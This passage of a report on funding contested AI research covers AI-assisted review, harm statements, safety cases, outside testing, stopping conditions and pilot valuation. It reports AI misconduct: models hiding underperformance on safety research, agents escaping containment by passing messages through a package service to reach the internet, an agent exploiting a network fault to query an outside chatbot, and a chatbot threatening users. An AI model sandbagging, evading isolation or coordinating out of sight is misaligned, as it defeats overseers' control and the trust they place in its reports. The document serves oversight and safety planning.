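The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in this study and may give better scores, but they still have weaknesses that matter for reviewing. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that they had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that reviews grants might likewise favour an application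 it had helped to write. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) adds that a model can do worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

Better models would also have few reliable examples of good reviews to learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that AI reviewers learn from human reviews, which are inconsistent and were rarely checked against later outcomes. AI risk researchers already use models as simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. A similar bias in a review of possible harm would make projects look safer than they are.

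Some funders and conferences already use models for narrower tasks. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses a model to identify weak proposals, and two people then quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. It rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and both people rate it as weak. This has slightly reduced the number of full reviews. ICLR offered reviewers a model's suggestions after they had written their reviews, and 27 percent of those who accepted the suggestions changed their reviews. Boudreau, who earlier studied how evaluators treat novel proposals, also sees a role for automation in filtering, but considers ranking at the frontier of knowledge a separate and harder problem.

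| Review task | Should a funder give it to a model? |
|---|---|
| Checking that an application is complete | Yes, with occasional human checks |
| Finding weak proposals | Yes, if people confirm each rejection |
| Suggesting questions and objections to reviewers | Yes |
| Breaking ties between harmless proposals of similar merit | Possibly, though a lottery is simpler |
| Ranking strong or unusual proposals | Not on this evidence |
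| Deciding whether a project is too dangerous to fund | No |

Sandström and Thelwall suggest using AI models to break ties between proposals. But applicants could rewrite their proposals until a similar model scored them highly, which would not improve their chances in a lottery.

For contested projects, an AI model is most useful as an extra critic. If it suggests a way the project could cause harm, a person can check the suggestion, and ruling out a false alarm takes an hour or two. If it finds no danger, the funder has learned very little, because nobody has tested how often models miss the dangers in a grant proposal. A funder should therefore use models to add questions to a review of harm, but never shorten the review because a model found no danger.

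## What can a funder require of a project before and during the grant?

Reviewers can raise doubts about a project, but the applicant usually has the information that would settle them. A funder can refuse to pay until the applicant supplies that information, and can make later payments depend on what the team does. The funder first has to decide how much to demand and from whom.

### Who has to prove what?

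How much evidence each side must supply can decide a disputed grant. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn against waiting for strong evidence of danger. They write about governments and AI companies, but most of their reasons apply to grants too. Companies choose which failures to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. And tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more evidence.

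Others want strong evidence before anyone acts. Casper and colleagues quote seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who think governments should have strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments. They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who consider estimates of the risk from very capable AI meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

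A heavy burden of proof on applicants can also stop useful safety work. Franzoni and Veugelers think that cautious panels already implicitly require researchers to remove the risk of failure before anyone funds them. Proving that a project is harmless could be even harder. A team that studies how AI systems deceive people can't know in advance everything it will find, and if it doesn't do the work, people will keep using systems that nobody has examined for deception.

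In an invented example, a funder receives 100 proposals, five of them dangerous, and asks every applicant for a convincing argument that the project is safe. Half of the 95 harmless teams and one in ten of the dangerous teams can produce one. On average, the rule stops 4.5 dangerous projects and 47.5 harmless ones. If the funder instead asks only when a critic has described a plausible way the project could cause harm, and critics do that for all five dangerous projects and 15 harmless ones, the rule stops an average of 4.5 dangerous projects and 7.5 harmless ones. The broader rule stops 40 more harmless projects and gives no extra protection, unless critics miss a danger that the applicant's own argument would have exposed.

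Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence.

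Refusing a grant is like the ban, and asking for a security plan or incident reports is like the label. A funder can therefore ask every applicant for a little information and keep the stricter requirements for projects that could plausibly cause harm. Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint about paperwork by noting that companies like OpenAI had already promised to do much of what they propose. That response doesn't help a research group of five people, so the first request should be short.

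Funders should ask every applicant to describe the worst plausible result of their work. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Applicants have a similar reason to keep quiet, since admitting a danger could lose them the grant. If everyone has to answer, a candid applicant won't stand out.

### A statement about harm, as at Stanford

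Stanford University has required such a statement for funding since 2020. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review. American universities already have boards that protect research subjects, but under federal guidance those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Most AI research at Stanford therefore went ahead without any board's review, and the designers of the Ethics and Society Review saw funding as a rare chance to make every researcher take part.

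Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and explains how the research design will reduce them. For example, a team that builds AI to keep students from dropping out might notice that the system could concentrate on students who are easy to retain and neglect those most at risk. The team could then add a specialist in inclusive education and test the system separately on different groups.

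The funding programme first judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to support to faculty members from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science. These reviewers read each team's statement, raise risks that the team missed, ask for changes, and send the programme a recommendation. The programme makes the final decision, but researchers get no money until they complete the process.

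The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked all the large projects and 29 percent of the small ones for at least one further exchange. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. People from outside the panel and the programme conducted the follow-up interviews, which makes polite answers less likely. But the researchers were describing their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group without the review. The evaluation also didn't measure whether the finished projects caused less harm.

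Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. The most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80 percent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 percent) and greater inequality (60 percent). Other common risks were loss of privacy, errors by the AI, exclusion of affected communities and mistakes by users. The list does not include capability spillover or loss of control over AI agents, so a funder of contested projects would have to ask about them explicitly.

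The form's questions can help researchers notice risks in their own projects. One team planned to build software that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic. While working through the examples in the form, the researchers realised that someone could use the software to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. The team consulted officials and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

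The review takes time and expertise. Stanford HAI suggests that a large agency could save effort by adding one or two specialists in social harm to an existing panel instead of creating a separate one. This seems unwise for contested projects, because a funder needs to judge their danger separately from their merit.

AI conferences have reviewed ethics too, but only once the research is complete. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others subject to ethical conditions. In 2023 ICLR's organisers checked 190 papers that had been flagged for ethics. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such reviews covered single rounds of review or ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether the reviews change research.

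### Making the case that a project is safe

If a project has a plausible route to serious harm, a short statement is not enough, and a funder can ask for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

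A safety case starts by stating the activity and conditions it covers and its main claim about safety. It then divides the main claim into supporting claims that people can check, each of which needs evidence. A useful case also lists what would undermine each claim.

For example, a research group might want to run 200 AI agents for a year to find better ways to detect deception in AI systems. It would use one named model on computers it controls. Its main claim would be that the work has less than a 0.1 percent chance of seriously harming outsiders.

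| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | Outside testers spend two weeks trying to get out and fail | A new connection or a more capable model |
| If the agents do get out, staff will stop them within ten minutes | Unannounced drills every month | An alarm at night that nobody answers |
| The methods won't help anyone train stronger AI | A private comparison with the best public tool | A gain above an agreed limit |
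| A thief would gain little from the software | A list of similar public tools | The software becomes much better than those tools |

If the group switches to a stronger model in the sixth month, this case no longer covers its work. The grant agreement should require a new one before the agents start again.

OpenAI moved towards safety cases in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and feedback). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

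In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards in three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back a release. An internal advisory group can check the decisions and a board committee oversees them, so the people judging safety belong to the organisation that wants to proceed. A funder has no product to delay, so it can be more sceptical.

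The July break-in also shows why a funder should ask whether any single fault could defeat several claims in a safety case at once. OpenAI had tried to separate its agents from one another and from the internet. But the agents left messages for one another in files on a service that stored software packages, then reached the internet through the same service. The two barriers might have looked independent in a safety case, but they had the same weak point.

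Even a careful safety case can be wrong. The disputes over collider safety showed that a flaw in the argument can matter more than the estimated risk, and the applicant is the person least likely to find such a flaw.

### Tests by outsiders

A funder can pay someone else to check the claims that matter most. OpenAI has begun to allow such checks. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the findings.

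The company under test helped write those rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors and wants time to fix problems before the assessors publish. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but it becomes a problem if the company can extend it indefinitely or describe an embarrassing result as a security matter.

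A funder can avoid some of this by choosing and paying the tester itself. The funder can give the team 30 days to fix a fault, after which the tester reports to the funder whether or not the team agrees. The tester should try to make the safeguards fail, since checking only that they exist reveals little. Nobody can test some claims in advance, such as claims about how companies would react to a reassuring result.

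### Publication rules

Open publication exposes mistakes, but it also spreads methods that could make AI more powerful. A funder needs to decide separately what the team must publish and what it must hold back.

Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, propose linking grants to registered reports. A journal reviews the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect data and, if it approves the plan, commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Funders could support studies whose plans a journal has accepted, or draw lots among them.

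This would help reduce false reassurance. A team that expects its oversight method to work would have to publish the result if it failed, and couldn't keep changing the test until the method passed. Bornmann and Schweiger acknowledge that the scheme is poorly suited to software and to large projects with many outputs, and many contested AI projects fit that description. It is also only a proposal, though journals already publish registered reports. The funder could still apply it to the few experiments that a safety case most depends on.

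Under their scheme, the plan is published even if nobody funds the study, which they claim as an advantage. For a dangerous project, such as one whose plan describes how to make AI agents train stronger models, publication could do the harm that refusing to fund it was meant to prevent.

A funder can require a team to publish its results while letting it keep methods private. For example, the team might have to announce that its oversight method missed 30 of 100 planted errors, but could keep the software that planted them private. Someone who isn't an author should decide within a fixed time what stays private, so that the team can't use the rule to hide a failure.

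The team should also report near misses. OpenAI now investigates any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody was hurt, according to 日本時事新聞. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal advisory group makes the decision if staff disagree. A funder could let a project's staff report incidents directly to it, which would help if the project's leaders wanted to keep them quiet.

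### Conditions for stopping

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that AI companies' policies already set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards are insufficient. Developers have a lot of room to interpret "insufficient", so a funder should prefer stopping conditions based on events that two people would agree had happened, like the checkable predictions that a supporter and a critic can agree on.

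A grant to the group with 200 agents might contain three such conditions. If an agent reaches the internet, the group stops all agents that day. If the group's tool beats the best public tool by more than the agreed limit, nobody releases it before a new review. If the head of security leaves, the funder holds the next payment until the group appoints a replacement.

A team also needs to be able to stop quickly once it decides to. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the shared computers that run the models, so it can stop a model even if the researcher hasn't written a stop function. Output also halts if the system itself fails.

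When a project needs to be stopped, the decision may take the most time. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research agent used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If people spent most of that time deciding, a faster off switch would have made little difference. The grant should therefore name one person who can stop the work without anyone else's approval, and another who must approve a restart.

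People are less likely to report a problem if they will lose their jobs as a result. A funder can promise to keep paying salaries for six months after a project stops for safety reasons. This makes stopping more expensive, but on a large grant it may be a cheap way to learn about problems early.

A funder can stop its own payments, but a team with other donors can carry on, and nobody can take back a method that is already public. The grant agreement should therefore include rules about release and security from the first payment, and those rules should still apply after the money ends.

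### Paying in stages

Staged funding gives the funder regular chances to use these conditions. The US military's research agency, DARPA, and venture capital investors often start with a small amount and give more as a project meets milestones. Franzoni and Veugelers describe the practice without measuring its results. They think it works best when a project can start small, run quick tests and set clear milestones. Much of natural science can't work this way because it needs expensive equipment and a lot of effort before it produces anything. They suspect this is one reason science funders have rarely copied DARPA.

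Some AI projects fit these conditions better than others. A team can test a software tool on a small model within weeks, but a new theory of how networks learn may produce nothing measurable for years. A funder could release money for the theory on a fixed schedule, as long as nothing dangerous has happened.

Milestones, such as the hiring and computing conditions on part of the Resolution grant, normally measure progress and don't test for harm. Funders of a contested project should therefore require evidence about danger as well as progress before each payment.

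The evidence for these requirements varies widely. Only Stanford's statement has been evaluated as a condition for AI grants, and that evaluation covered researchers' opinions of it.

| Requirement | Experience so far | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about harm | More than 160 proposals at Stanford, with a survey in the first year | That it prevents harm |
| Safety case | Long use in other industries, early guidelines at OpenAI | That it suits research grants |
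| Outside tests | A first phase with four groups at OpenAI | That assessors stay independent |
| Publishing whatever the result | Registered reports at some journals | That funders should tie grants to it |
| Stopping conditions | Company policies and a working stop system at OpenAI | That a funder would enforce them |
| Payment in stages | Common at DARPA and in venture capital | That it limits harm as well as waste |

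### What a pilot is worth

A pilot can be the first stage of a grant. Its value comes from the chance that it changes the funder's decision. For example, a project would bring 100 units of benefit, and would do 2,000 units of harm if it went wrong. One camp of experts puts the chance of harm at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. The funder thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right.

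| | Optimists are right | Worried camp is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Benefit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 200 | 110 |
| Balance | +80 | −100 | −10 |

Funding the project now is worth −10 and declining is worth 0, so the funder declines. It would fund the project if it thought the chance of harm was below 5 percent, because 5 percent of 2,000 is 100.

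Suppose the funder could run a harmless pilot that would show for certain which camp is right. Half the time the optimists are right, and the funder funds a project worth 80. Otherwise it declines and gets 0, so the average is 0.5 × 80, or 40. Since declining without a pilot is worth 0, the funder should be willing to give up as much as 40 units for the pilot, including its cost and any loss from the delay.

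Real pilot studies are sometimes wrong. If this one points to the right camp 80 percent of the time, whichever camp that is, reassuring and alarming results are equally likely.

- After a reassuring result, the optimists have an 80 percent chance of being right. The project is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 100, or 44, so the funder pays for it. The chance of harm is now 2.8 percent.
- After an alarming result, the optimists have only a 20 percent chance of being right. The project is worth 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 100, or −64, so the funder declines. The chance of harm is now 8.2 percent.

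The pilot is therefore worth 0.5 × 44 + 0.5 × 0, or 22. If a is the chance that the pilot's result supports the right camp, the pilot is worth 90a − 50, which falls to zero when a is about 56 percent. A less accurate pilot is worthless because the funder would decline whatever the result.

This calculation assumes that the funder declines after an alarming result. By then the project has staff and supporters, and its founders can point to everything that went well. If the funder gives in to that pressure half the time, it loses another 0.5 × 0.5 × 64, or 16 units, and the pilot is worth only 6. If it always gives in, it is back at −10, the same as without a pilot. The funder should write down before the pilot starts which result would make it decline.

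A pilot can be dangerous too. If it carries a tenth of the full project's chance of harm, that chance averages 0.55 percent, and the expected harm is 11 units. The pilot that is right 80 percent of the time is then worth 11 units instead of 22. If it carries a fifth of the full project's chance of harm, the expected harm is 22 units and the pilot is worth nothing.

A realistic trial may be a better pilot than a safer toy experiment because it may reveal more. A harmless experiment that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 4. A trial that is right 90 percent of the time but carries a tenth of the full project's danger is worth 20, which is 31 for the information minus 11 for the danger. A funder could accept that trade, but it would be exposing outsiders to a small risk to learn about a larger one, so it should first look for a safer way to get the same information.

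The answer also depends on other funders. If there is a 60 percent chance that someone else will pay for the full project, declining is worth 0.6 × −10, or −6, rather than 0. That is still better than funding the project, which is worth −10. But a pilot helps less, because another funder may pay for the full project even if the pilot's result is alarming.

| What happens | Expected value | Gain over declining without a pilot |
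|---|---|---|
| The funder declines without a pilot | −6 | 0 |
| It runs the pilot and keeps the result to itself | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| It runs the pilot, and other funders also refuse after an alarming result | 22 | 28 |

The second row comes from 0.5 × 44 for a reassuring result plus 0.5 × 0.6 × −64 for an alarming one. If others were certain to fund the project, a private pilot would be worth nothing.

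A pilot is worth more when other funders act on its result than when there are no other funders, because it can stop a dangerous project that would otherwise have gone ahead. The pilot agreement should therefore let the funder share the result with anyone else considering the project, and keep the method confidential if it could be misused.
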